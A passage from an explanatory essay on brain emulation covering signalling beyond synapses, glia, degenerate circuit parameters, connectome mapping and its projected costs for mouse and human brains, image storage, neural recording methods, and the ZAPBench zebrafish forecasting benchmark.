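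Part of the explanation was signalling outside the synapses. The team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators. These worms had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. This probably underestimates how many pairs signal outside the synapses, because many may use both synapses and peptides. For example, when the team activated RID, a neuron with only a few weak outgoing synapses, three types of neuron responded strongly, although they should barely have reacted according to the simulation. In the mutants, these responses were weaker or absent.

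The simulation's assumptions may be wrong, which would make the connectome look less informative than it is. The engineered worms were also unhealthy, and moved at 0.02 millimetres a second under the experimental drug, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Peptides spread by diffusion, which may work much better in a millimetre-long worm than in a mammal. However, the responses to RID don't depend on the simulation, so at least some of the worm's signals travel by routes that the connectome doesn't show.

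Other methods may be able to map these routes. In most of the 53 pairs, the first neuron makes a peptide that fits a receptor on the second. A scan that also identified these peptides and receptors would give a builder a list of likely connections, but someone would still have to measure which ones the animal uses and how strong they are.

### Glia

Glia insulate axons, supply neurons with energy and clear used neurotransmitter from synapses. A model can reproduce some of these effects without including glia, for instance by making each synaptic signal fade at the right speed. That shortcut fails if glia process information themselves.

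Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues reported in 2019 that some glia in larval zebrafish track failed attempts to swim and make the fish give up. They put fish in a virtual environment where swimming no longer moved them forward, and the fish struggled for a while before giving up. Calcium built up in a type of glial cell as the failed attempts accumulated. Activating these cells made the fish stop swimming, and silencing them made the fish less likely to give up. A model with only the neurons would lack the cells that add up the failures. The experiment covers one behaviour in the larvae of one fish species, so it does little to show how much human thought depends on glia.

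### Lasting change through learning

A copy that keeps what an animal has learned and can still learn more would have to include both the strengths of the animal's synapses at the time of the scan and the rules by which those strengths change. With the strengths alone, the copy might keep the animal's memories and skills but, like a minimal emulation without plasticity, could never add to them.

A wiring diagram that leaves out plasticity can also misrepresent how the brain currently works. Randi and colleagues give the example of the fly's head compass, a circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing. Plasticity there strengthens or selects some connections from a larger set of possible ones. A model that gave every connection the same strength would include possibilities that the fly wasn't using.

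A copy with plasticity has a different weakness, because errors in a learning rule can build up. If a rule strengthens a synapse by an extra 1% each day, the synapse will be about twice as strong as it should be after 70 days. A copy could therefore pass a one-minute test and deteriorate over the following months, so checking the learning rules would require much longer observation than checking a reflex.

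### One wiring diagram, opposite behaviour

Many of these missing details are what modellers call parameters: the numbers that determine how each neuron and synapse behaves. Even two neurons are enough to show why a connectome can't supply them. Suppose that neurons A and B each have a synapse onto the other, and that each also receives a steady input that would make it fire 12 spikes a second by itself. If *w* is the effect of each synapse, their firing rates settle where

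A = 12 + *w* × B, B = 12 + *w* × A

The synapses excite if *w* is positive and inhibit if it is negative. Suppose A receives extra input worth 3 spikes a second.

| Both synapses | Before the extra input | After the extra input to A |
|---|---|---|
| Excite (*w* = 0.5) | A = 24, B = 24 | A = 28, B = 26 |
| Inhibit (*w* = −0.5) | A = 8, B = 8 | A = 12, B = 6 |

Stimulating A makes B fire more in the first circuit and less in the second, but a wiring diagram without signs would look the same for both. Knowing the signs wouldn't be enough either. If *w* is −2 and firing rates can't fall below zero, whichever neuron starts out firing faster silences the other and keeps firing at 12 spikes a second, so the circuit acts as a switch that stores which neuron was ahead.

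Larger networks have many more unknowns. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, call realistic models of spiking networks "necessarily underconstrained" even when they include the best available data on connectivity.

### Different parameters, the same activity

Adjusting a model's parameters until its activity matches recordings from the brain may not identify the right parameters. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed why in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004). They modelled a circuit from the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion that produces a repeating three-part rhythm. The model had three cells and a fixed wiring diagram, and they ran more than 20 million versions with different synapse strengths and membrane properties. About 450,000 of them, or 2%,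 produced a rhythm within the range recorded from real animals. Some of these had very different parameters but almost indistinguishable rhythms.

Models of mammalian circuits can also produce similar activity with very different synapse strengths. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* describes 47 acceptable models of the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in telling similar memories apart. It compares four with similar activity and performance but enormously different synapse strengths. In one of the four, an entire class of neurons never fired. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes ten models trained without the requirement that synapses have realistic strengths. They matched recorded firing rates about as well as models trained with that requirement, but in one group of neurons the stronger links were between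 cells with dissimilar preferences instead of similar ones.

If many combinations of parameters produce healthy activity, a copy might work without every number being exactly right. Real animals seem to have different combinations too. *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents* notes that connection strengths and cell properties vary substantially from one animal to another.

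But it also makes averages risky. Suppose that a circuit works only when two strengths multiply to 12. One animal has strengths of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. Both circuits work, but a circuit with their average strengths, 4 and 4, fails because the product is 16. The "species generic" emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom describe could fail in this way if its builders filled gaps in the data with typical values.

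*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that neurons with very different internal parameters can behave alike in isolation but respond differently to the same disturbance. A copy with the wrong parameters could therefore match a brain at rest but respond incorrectly to a neuromodulator.

Perturbation experiments can expose such errors. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares models fitted to recordings from the cortex with experiments that used light to control chosen neurons. How closely the simulated effects matched the real ones varied greatly with the model's design.

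### How far a few recordings can help

Recordings become much more informative when the modeller also has the wiring diagram. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied this with pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network stood in for the brain. A "student" network had the same connections but not the teacher's values for each neuron, such as how strongly it responds to input. The researchers adjusted the student until it matched the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest.

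*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a longer account of the work, confirms that a connectome alone often isn't enough to determine a network's activity. But after training on a small number of recorded neurons, the student network predicted the activity of unrecorded ones well above chance when it had the connectome, and failed without it. The results covered several networks, including ones based on the connectomes of a movement circuit in the fly larva and the head-direction circuit in the adult fly.

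The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in it, rather than on the number of neurons. If a thousand neurons all rise and fall together, their activity has one dimension, and recording one of them reveals a lot about the others. If they form ten groups that vary independently, a modeller needs information about all ten. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most useful to record next, which matters for large brains, where researchers can't record every cell.

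Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result makes the ambiguity look much less hopeless, but their student network had advantages that a brain modeller wouldn't. Its connectome was correct, and its teacher was another artificial network of the same general kind. In a worm, some signals travel by peptides, so a student given only the synapses would lack connections that no adjustment of its neurons could fully replace. An emulation would also have to do much better than "well above chance". And the activity of a brain doing many different things may have far more dimensions than that of a circuit for one task.

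Zanichelli and colleagues propose testing which details matter by experiment, starting with small animals. Researchers would record a worm, larval zebrafish or fruit fly, then map the wiring and molecules of the same individual. They would combine all of these data in one model, then remove gap junctions, peptides or dendritic compartments and see which predictions failed. The results for a worm might not hold for a human, but they would give the builders of larger models a reason to include some details and leave out others.

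## How is a brain's wiring mapped, and what would a mouse or human map cost?

Researchers need a map of the animal's wiring before they can test which details matter, and the parts to be mapped are very small. Zanichelli and colleagues put the width of a synapse at 200 to 800 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but the gap between its two sides is only 20 to 30 nanometres, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. Specialists in connectomics, the field that makes these maps, therefore want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. Ordinary light microscopes blur together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, so researchers have relied on electron microscopes.

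### From tissue to wiring diagram

Researchers first flush preservatives through the brain as they kill the animal. They then remove the brain and stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes and dense clusters of protein stand out under an electron microscope.

Next, a machine cuts the tissue into slices with a diamond knife. A piece of human cortex about a cubic millimetre in size yielded 5,019 slices, each about 30 nanometres thick, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. Some teams instead image the surface of a solid block, shave off a thin layer and image the new surface. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which gives finer detail in depth. But the method destroys each layer, so nobody can image it again.

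Imaging the slices of human cortex took a year. The fastest electron microscopes now scan with 91 beams at once and can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second. Including pauses for maintenance and changing samples, they average 100 to 200 million. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 500 million billion voxels that are each 10 nanometres wide. Twenty of these microscopes, each averaging 200 million voxels a second, would need about four years to image it.

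Software then aligns each image with its neighbours. A small misalignment can make a thin axon seem to stop at the edge of one slice or continue into the wrong cell on the next. Poor alignment is one of the main causes of later mistakes.

Once the images are aligned, another program identifies which voxels belong to the same cell. Google uses flood-filling networks, which start from a single pixel and find all the others that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). In early projects, people did this by hand, which took about 11 hours per neuron.

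The software has to be extremely reliable, because an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices if each is 20 nanometres thick. A program with a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing the axon at each slice would follow only about 37% of such axons from end to end.

The program makes two kinds of mistakes. In a false split, it breaks one neuron into pieces, and any synapses on a detached piece are missing from that neuron's connections. In a false merge, it joins parts of different neurons, so it assigns one cell's synapses to another. Proofreaders check the images and correct both kinds of mistakes by adding missing pieces and removing wrong ones.

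Software also finds the synapses, by looking for signs such as a cluster of neurotransmitter packets on one side of a membrane and a dense patch of protein on the other, and records which cell lies on each side. The output is a list of pairs of neurons and the number of synapses between them. Its accuracy depends on the tracing, because if the program has attached a branch to the wrong neuron, even a correctly detected synapse on that branch produces a wrong entry.

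### What researchers have mapped so far

| Tissue | Approximate size | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 300 neurons | First map finished in 1986, about nine more since |
| Female fly, brain (FlyWire) | 140,000 neurons | Finished in 2024 |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,000 neurons | Finished, published in September 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | 100,000 neurons | Imaged and traced, proofreading under way |
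| Mouse, visual cortex (MICrONS) | 1 mm³, 120,000 neurons | Traced, about 2% of neurons fully proofread |
| Human, temporal cortex | 1 mm³, 16,000 neurons | Traced, about 100 neurons fully proofread |

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge took 15 years to make the first worm map. They traced every neuron by hand and combined images from several worms, so even this map isn't a copy of one individual. *Large-volume EM and connectomics* (Jékely, 2025) reports that it contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions.

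Software traced the neurons in FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain, but people still had to proofread the result. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories, helped by volunteers, spent an estimated 33 person-years on proofreading. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 28 minutes per neuron.

The Janelia research campus in Virginia and its partners took about ten years to make the male fly map. According to Januszewski and Jain, it contains 125 million connections and is the largest finished brain map by number of neurons. A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord is now also available, so biologists can compare the sexes, or look for differences between individuals in regions that both sexes share.

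Even a finished map contains stray fragments that aren't attached to a neuron. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that attached 200,000 of these fragments to neurons in the male fly map. This would have taken a proofreader four years, and it raised the share of connections assigned to a neuron at both ends by only 1.3 percentage points.

The zebrafish map is running late. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expected one connectome, from a larva whose brain activity researchers had already recorded, to be ready in 2026. In September, Google released a preliminary dataset of one larva's brain activity and structure, but Januszewski and Jain still listed the fully proofread map as upcoming.

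Researchers have finished mapping only small samples of mammal brains, and those maps are mostly uncorrected. The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a project funded by a US intelligence research agency. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports 1,046,656 proofreading edits by September 2024. Teams corrected the neurons their own studies needed, so some cells are far more complete than others. The US National Institutes of Health is now funding an effort to map about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of a mouse brain.

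The human sample came from a woman having surgery for epilepsy. Its volume was about 1.05 cubic millimetres, and an average human brain is about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the sample was about 0.00009% of a brain, or one part in 1.1 million. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. The first figure is roughly right, but the second is almost 90 times too small.

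### Automating the proofreading

A mouse neuron takes much longer to proofread than a fly neuron because it is larger and has more complicated branches. The pyramidal cells of the cortex, which have long, fine axons, are among the hardest. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 40 hours to proofread just the part of one such axon near the cell body. At a wage of $10 an hour, that would cost $400.

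Google's PATHFINDER is meant to remove most of this work. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues describe a system that cuts the images into fragments, proposes many ways of joining them and scores the resulting shapes. The scoring uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. A candidate with two cell bodies, for example, should score badly because a neuron has only one. Earlier programs judged each join mainly from the small region around it, where a wrong connection can look reasonable.

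The team tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method, and the team calculated that a proofreader could check up to 84 times as much tissue in the same time. The 84-fold figure comes from a comparison with earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain, not from a trial in which the same people used both methods. The images were also of high quality and came from one type of microscope. PATHFINDER later improved after its developers added artificial neurons to its training data. But in September 2026 two of those developers wrote that checking and annotating a fly map still takes people years.

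The gains reported for other tools are smaller. Huang and colleagues found that Autoproof could deliver 90% of the benefit of one proofreading task at 20% of the cost. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4% reduction in proofreading time. *RoboEM* describes software that could entirely replace human annotators in tests, but the tests used blocks of tissue only 0.1 to 0.15 millimetres on a side, which are too small to contain long stretches of axon. The reported gains range from 1.5-fold to 84-fold, but they can't be ranked because the teams used different images, tasks and baselines.

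### Swollen tissue, coloured neurons and X-rays

Electron microscopes are expensive and can't show most molecules. Expansion microscopy addresses both problems. Researchers soak preserved tissue in a gel, anchor its proteins to the gel and add water. The gel swells evenly and pulls the proteins apart, so two structures 20 nanometres apart might end up 400 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. Fluorescent labels can then mark particular proteins in the same sample.

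*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can replace electron microscopy in small samples. The method, LICONN, distinguished details about 20 nanometres apart across the image and 50 nanometres in depth. It used a standard light microscope and tracing software borrowed from electron microscopy, which was about as accurate as it is on electron-microscope images. The team also labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones.

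LICONN is slow, however. It took 6.5 hours to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue. At that rate, one microscope running continuously would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, and 74 would need five years. Faster light microscopes exist, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that combining them with this kind of tissue preparation could match the speed of electron microscopy, but nobody has used the combination to image a whole mammalian brain at the resolution needed to trace every neuron.

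Protein barcodes address the proofreading bottleneck by making neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers use viruses to carry genes into a living animal's neurons, and each neuron makes its own random combination of marker proteins. After expanding the tissue, they stain for one set of markers at a time and record which ones each cell contains. If a slice is missing or an axon becomes too faint to follow, the software can look for a piece with the same combination on the other side of the gap, so a tracing error doesn't have to cut off the rest of the axon.

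*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a pilot in part of a mouse's hippocampus by E11 Bio, the nonprofit behind the most ambitious version. The pilot used 18 markers, each either present or absent, which allows 2¹⁸ (262,144) different barcodes. If a mouse brain's 70 million neurons were spread evenly across these barcodes, about 267 neurons would share each one. This might be tolerable, because two cells with the same barcode will usually be far apart, and the software can also use their position and shape.

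Getting the barcodes into every neuron is a bigger obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report that an improved virus, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. The markers must also spread evenly along each axon, or its far end will appear to have a different barcode from the cell body. They conclude that barcoding can't yet map a whole brain.

X-ray microscopes could reduce the slicing needed, because X-rays pass through tissue several millimetres thick. These microscopes have resolved individual synapses in specialised laboratory conditions. But they need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and researchers already compete for time on the few that exist. High doses of X-rays also damage the sample.

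An international collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image a whole human brain with X-rays and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. One beam running continuously at that speed would take about 2.3 years to image a human brain. However, SYNAPSE's images will have a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is enough to locate cells and follow large bundles of axons but not to find synapses, so the resulting map would not be a connectome.

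### The price of a mouse connectome

In 2023, the British medical charity Wellcome published a report on what a complete mouse connectome would require. According to Schons, the report estimated $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years in total. For 70 million neurons, the proofreading cost works out to $100–300 per neuron.

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* says that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. At 2,000 hours a year, that is just under three hours for each of a mouse brain's 70 million neurons, far less than the 40 hours for a pyramidal cell's nearby axon. The two figures are compatible only if most mouse neurons are much easier to correct than pyramidal cells or the map's users accept less complete axons. If every neuron took 40 hours, the work would take 1.4 million person-years. Careful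 proofreading by the old methods could therefore cost more than the top of the $7–21 billion range.

Schons argues that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could bring the price of a mouse map down to about $100 million and the time to about five years. That total, including imaging, would be about $1.43 per neuron. Later in the essay, he estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars and each later one in the tens of millions.

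Payne gives enough detail to check these figures step by step. He adapts Wellcome's estimates and adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons, which alone is eight times Schons's total. He expects expansion microscopy to cut imaging costs tenfold and more efficient software to cut tracing costs 10- to 100-fold. The table applies those savings and PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain to the original estimates.

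| Step | Wellcome estimate | Claimed saving | Cost after the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 10-fold | $20–30 million |
| Alignment and tracing | $800 million | 10- to 100-fold | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 84-fold | $83–250 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | $111–360 million |

If every claimed saving came true, the map would cost between $111 million and $360 million. This fits Schons's "low hundreds of millions" better than his $100 million. Barcodes or better software would have to remove more of the proofreading to bring the cost down to $100 million. The table leaves out the costs of storage and of developing the methods.

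Each saving is supported only by small-scale evidence. PATHFINDER works on electron-microscope images of one block of mouse cortex. Software has traced neurons in tissue expanded with LICONN, in samples hundreds of thousands of times smaller than a mouse brain. E11 has read 18 markers in a piece of hippocampus. Nobody has shown that barcodes can reach nearly every neuron, that PATHFINDER's gains carry over to expanded tissue, or that all of these methods work together on a whole brain. The tenfold saving on imaging and the five-year schedule are projections, partly from an organisation that is raising money to do the work.

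In December 2024, Payne set out a plan for E11 in which the number of barcodes and the volume imaged would grow about tenfold every year, leading to a complete mouse map by the end of 2029. Four months later, The New York Times (2025) reported that mapping a mouse brain would take decades or centuries with existing methods, and that scientists would need further tricks to finish in ten years.

The long-term trend gives some support to the optimists. Schons estimates that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues project about $1 per neuron by 2030. But the past fall in cost took nearly 40 years and compares different species. Going from $100 for a fly neuron to $1 for a mouse neuron would require another hundredfold drop in a few years, even though mouse neurons are much larger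 and harder to map.

### From a mouse to a human

Multiplying each cost per neuron by 86 billion gives a first estimate for a human brain.

| Basis | Cost per neuron | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's low estimate, proofreading only | $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Wellcome's high estimate, proofreading only | $300 | $21 billion | $26 trillion |
| Schons's estimate, whole map | $1.43 | $100 million | $123 billion |

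Schons uses the same kind of extrapolation to estimate that the first human map would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. He calculates that the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron to map a human connectome within a $1 billion budget.

The extrapolation is rough because most of the costs don't depend directly on the number of neurons. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 2,400 times the volume, and a microscope has to scan the volume. Scaled by volume, Schons's $100 million becomes $240 billion. The cost of proofreading depends more on the length and complexity of the axons. Many human axons are much longer than any in a mouse, so software with the same error rate per millimetre would make more mistakes on each one.

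Other costs should grow more slowly. A laboratory can use the same microscopes and software for many pieces of tissue, and a project this large would probably lead to cheaper equipment. Schons gives a higher cost for the first map than for later ones because much of the initial cost is for microscopes.

Some obstacles might appear only in brains larger than a mouse's. Zanichelli and colleagues note that cutting smooth slabs of tissue, the step before fine slicing or expansion, becomes harder as brains get larger. In expansion, a gel that grows 20-fold in every direction grows 8,000-fold in volume, so a half-millilitre mouse brain would swell to 4 litres and a human brain to about 9,600 litres. Technicians would have to stain, wash and image all the expanded tissue without distorting the pieces or mixing up their order. With electron microscopes, by one estimate, the work would take about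 30,000 machines running in parallel for a decade.

Nobody can put a reliable margin of error on these human figures, but they show that even at the optimistic cost per neuron, a human connectome would require the resources of a government or a very large company. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), a quantitative comparison of microscopes, similarly concludes that a mouse map might be possible in the near future but a human one remains a more distant goal.

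### Storing the images

The size of the image files depends on the volume of the brain. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a mouse brain contains 500 million billion voxels, which would fill one exabyte (a million terabytes) at two bytes each. Wellcome's report gives about half that, which would correspond to one byte per voxel. Human brains range from about 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, so images of one at the same resolution would fill 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes at two bytes per voxel.

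The human cortex sample offers an independent check. Its images take up 1.4 petabytes, and multiplying by 1.1 million to cover the whole brain gives about 1.6 zettabytes. One estimate that Zanichelli and colleagues cite puts the world's digital storage capacity at about 16 zettabytes in 2025, so the raw images of one human brain would fill about a tenth of it.

Using 25-nanometre voxels instead of 10-nanometre ones would reduce the human total to between 128 and 180 exabytes, but specialists want voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres to trace thin axons and identify synapses.

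Compression is more promising, because researchers have already shrunk such images 128-fold without making the later tracing worse. If this worked for a whole brain, the mouse images would take up about 8 petabytes and the human images about 16 to 22 exabytes, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider feasible for a well-funded project.

Payne estimates that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud without compression would cost more than $1 billion, ten times Schons's budget for the whole map. A 128-fold reduction in data would bring that down to about $8 million. Barcodes increase the amount of data because each marker adds another channel to the images. With 20 channels, the raw data would be 20 times larger. E11 therefore plans to process the images as they come off the microscope and keep only a compact version. But if a later study finds that some discarded detail matters, the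 team would have to image the tissue again or, if it no longer exists, map another brain.

### What a map of dead tissue lacks

A connectome records an animal's wiring at one moment. Some synapses change within minutes, and axons and dendrites can grow or retract over days or weeks. A single map doesn't show which connections were new, which were about to disappear or what rules governed the changes.

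Other evidence can fill some of this gap. Januszewski and Jain describe a study in which researchers combined a connectome of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other information to model how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals.

Gap junctions are hard to find in electron-microscope images because they are only about 2 nanometres wide, smaller than a voxel in a typical map. Expansion microscopy can show them, along with some of the molecules that electron microscopes miss, but researchers have to choose which proteins to label. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a program to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the structural images alone, which could reduce the amount of staining needed.

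Even a well-labelled map would need recordings from the same animal, and collecting both is expensive. Schons reports that one project recorded and then imaged the brain of a single zebrafish larva, which has fewer neurons than a fruit fly, and that the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

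## How much of a living brain's activity can be recorded, and can a model be learned from recordings alone?

Recordings from a living brain can show what a map of dead tissue can't, such as when each neuron fires and how strongly it responds. Modellers can also check a finished model against them. But each recording method is limited in speed, coverage or the ability to tell neurons apart, and nobody has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to distinguish single spikes. Some researchers train machine-learning models on the available recordings without using any wiring data.

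### Four ways to record a brain

To record with electrodes, a researcher pushes a thin probe into the brain, and metal contacts along it pick up the small voltage changes that spikes cause in the fluid around nearby neurons. The probe measures voltage thousands of times a second, fast enough to catch individual spikes. Each contact usually picks up spikes from several neurons, so software has to use the spikes' shapes to work out which neuron produced each one. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and can now record several thousand.

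Calcium imaging covers many more neurons but is slower. Calcium enters a neuron during a spike and makes it glow, but the glow can last hundreds of milliseconds longer than the spike, so spikes close together merge into one flash. The recording may show that a neuron was active but not whether it fired three times or five.

Voltage imaging uses molecules whose brightness changes with the voltage across a neuron's membrane, so it can show single spikes. Since a spike lasts about a millisecond, the camera has to take hundreds of frames a second, and it collects very little light in each one. Brighter light helps, but it heats the tissue and makes the molecules fade sooner. The largest recordings cover tens of thousands of neurons.

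Functional MRI (fMRI) requires no surgery or genetic engineering, so researchers can use it on healthy people. As JNS's *Made in Israel* explains, active neurons change the blood supply around them, and the scanner tracks the blood's oxygen level. It doesn't measure electrical signals, and the oxygen level takes several seconds to rise and fall after a burst of activity. The most powerful scanners in common research use take each measurement from a voxel, a small block of tissue about a millimetre wide. The cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers mapped contained about 16,000 neurons, so a single fMRI measurement can combine the effects of thousands of cells.

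| Method | What it measures | Timing | Largest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Voltage just outside neurons | Single spikes | Several thousand neurons |
| Calcium imaging | Calcium inside neurons | Tenths of a second to seconds | About a million neurons |
| Voltage imaging | Voltage across membranes | Single spikes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Functional MRI | Oxygen in the blood | Seconds | Whole human brain, but no individual neurons |

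The most complete recordings of brain activity come from calcium imaging, which has captured about half of a worm's neurons at once, about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, and about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, or about 1.4% of the neurons in its brain. The worm figure is low for such a small animal partly because researchers usually film only the head.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data in the largest recordings, counting both the number of neurons and the measurements per second, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. A microscope that films a million neurons twice a second makes 2 million measurements a second. But measuring all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain every millisecond would require 70 billion measurements a second, 35,000 times as many.

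Large recordings also tend to come from animals that can't move freely, because a microscope needs a steady view. Methods for tracking neuromodulators and neuropeptides cover even less of the brain than those for electrical activity.

### Why a mammal's brain is hard to record

In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues examined what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain at millisecond resolution. They concluded that every existing approach would have to improve by orders of magnitude.

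Recording a whole brain with electrodes is difficult because so many would be needed. A mouse brain has about 140,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, and an electrode contact can detect spikes from roughly a tenth of a millimetre away. Nearly 600 neurons lie within that distance, but software can usually separate the spikes of only a few. Even at ten neurons per contact, a whole mouse brain would need 7 million contacts, and the probes carrying them would push aside or destroy some of the tissue being recorded.

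Microscopes avoid this damage, but brain tissue scatters visible light. A zebrafish larva is small and transparent, so a microscope can film most of its brain through the skin. Infrared light scatters less, but in a mouse it typically gives clear images only to a depth of about a millimetre, which is enough for much of the cortex. To reach deeper neurons, a surgeon has to insert a lens or remove the tissue above them.

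MRI can image the whole brain, but it depends on signals from the hydrogen in water. Water molecules drift, and their signals take time to recover between measurements, so the scanner can't detect events that are too small or too fast. A stronger magnet helps but doesn't remove these limits.

One alternative is to scatter tiny recording devices through the brain, but the power they used would heat the tissue. The devices in a mouse brain would also have to transmit 70 billion bits a second, even if each measurement were a single bit that showed whether a neuron had fired in the last millisecond. Marblestone and colleagues found that radio would need too much power at that rate. Infrared light or ultrasound might work, but only if the electronics became far more efficient.

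Engineered enzymes could also record a neuron's activity inside the cell by writing it into a molecule such as DNA, which researchers would read after the animal died. This would avoid the need to get signals out of a living brain, but enzymes work at irregular speeds, which would blur the timing of the spikes.

These limits apply to particular methods and don't rule out a complete recording. Still, Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings to cover only part of any large brain for the foreseeable future, even if complete wiring maps become affordable. Anyone who wants to emulate a mammal will probably have to infer from the structure and molecules of most of its neurons what those neurons do.

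### Why watching isn't enough

Even a complete recording would leave some questions open about which neurons cause others to fire. If neuron B always fires just after neuron A, A may be causing B to fire, or a third neuron, C, may be driving both, with a slightly longer delay on the way to B. The recordings of A and B would look the same in either case. If a researcher silences A but B keeps firing, A wasn't the cause.

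Recording C as well would help, but in a mouse C is probably among the 98% or more of neurons that nobody recorded. Precise timing would also help, but calcium imaging is often too slow to show which neuron fired first. Recordings may also miss some of what a brain can do. For example, a connection that matters only when an animal is starving will have little effect on recordings of a well-fed one.

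Researchers usually perturb chosen neurons with optogenetics, the light-based method that Randi and colleagues used on worms. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to extend such work to learn how every neuron in a small nervous system responds to its inputs.

The same plan wouldn't work for a mouse. At the worm experiments' rate of one neuron every 30 seconds, activating each of a mouse's 70 million neurons once would take about 67 years, without testing any combinations. Perturbing many neurons at once would be faster, but the results would be harder to interpret. For mammals, researchers can use perturbation to test a model at selected points, but they need wiring data to constrain the rest.

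### Activity and wiring from the same animal

To combine the two kinds of data, researchers must match the cells in a film of the living brain with the cells in images of its structure. Each matched neuron then has both a record of its activity and a list of its connections. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that, in artificial networks, a wiring diagram makes a small number of recordings much more informative. A dataset of matched neurons could show whether this also holds for a real brain.

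Fish Fire&Wire, the preliminary zebrafish dataset that Google released in September 2026, is of this kind. MICrONS did something similar for a small part of one mouse's brain, recording neurons in the visual cortex before mapping them.

These datasets are still incomplete descriptions of the animals. The structural maps often lack molecular labels, and a recording of a few hours covers only a small part of what an animal does in its life.

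### Forecasting a zebrafish's brain activity

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of how well a model can forecast brain activity. Google Research built it with Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Radboud University. The data come from one six-day-old zebrafish larva, whose wiring the team is also mapping.

The researchers held the larva's head still in a virtual environment for about two hours. In one condition, stripes moved beneath the fish, which swam as if against a current. A computer used electrical signals from the tail to estimate how hard the fish was swimming and changed the speed of the stripes accordingly. Eight other conditions included flashing lights, moving dots and darkness.

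A microscope scanned the brain every 0.914 seconds, and software extracted the activity of 71,721 neurons, about 72% of a larva's total. A neuron firing 20 times a second would spike about 18 times between scans, so ZAPBench tests forecasts of slow changes in calcium and can't show whether a model predicts individual spikes correctly.

A model receives either 4 scans (about 4 seconds) or 256 scans (about 4 minutes) and has to predict the next 32, or roughly half a minute. It may also receive information about what the fish was seeing and where each neuron is. The score is the mean absolute error. For a forecast *h* scans ahead, this is

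error(*h*) = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity|

where the average covers all the neurons and all the starting times in the test. A lower score is better. For eight of the nine conditions, the researchers used 70% of the data for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for the final test. They kept the ninth entirely for testing, to see how models would handle a situation that was absent from their training.

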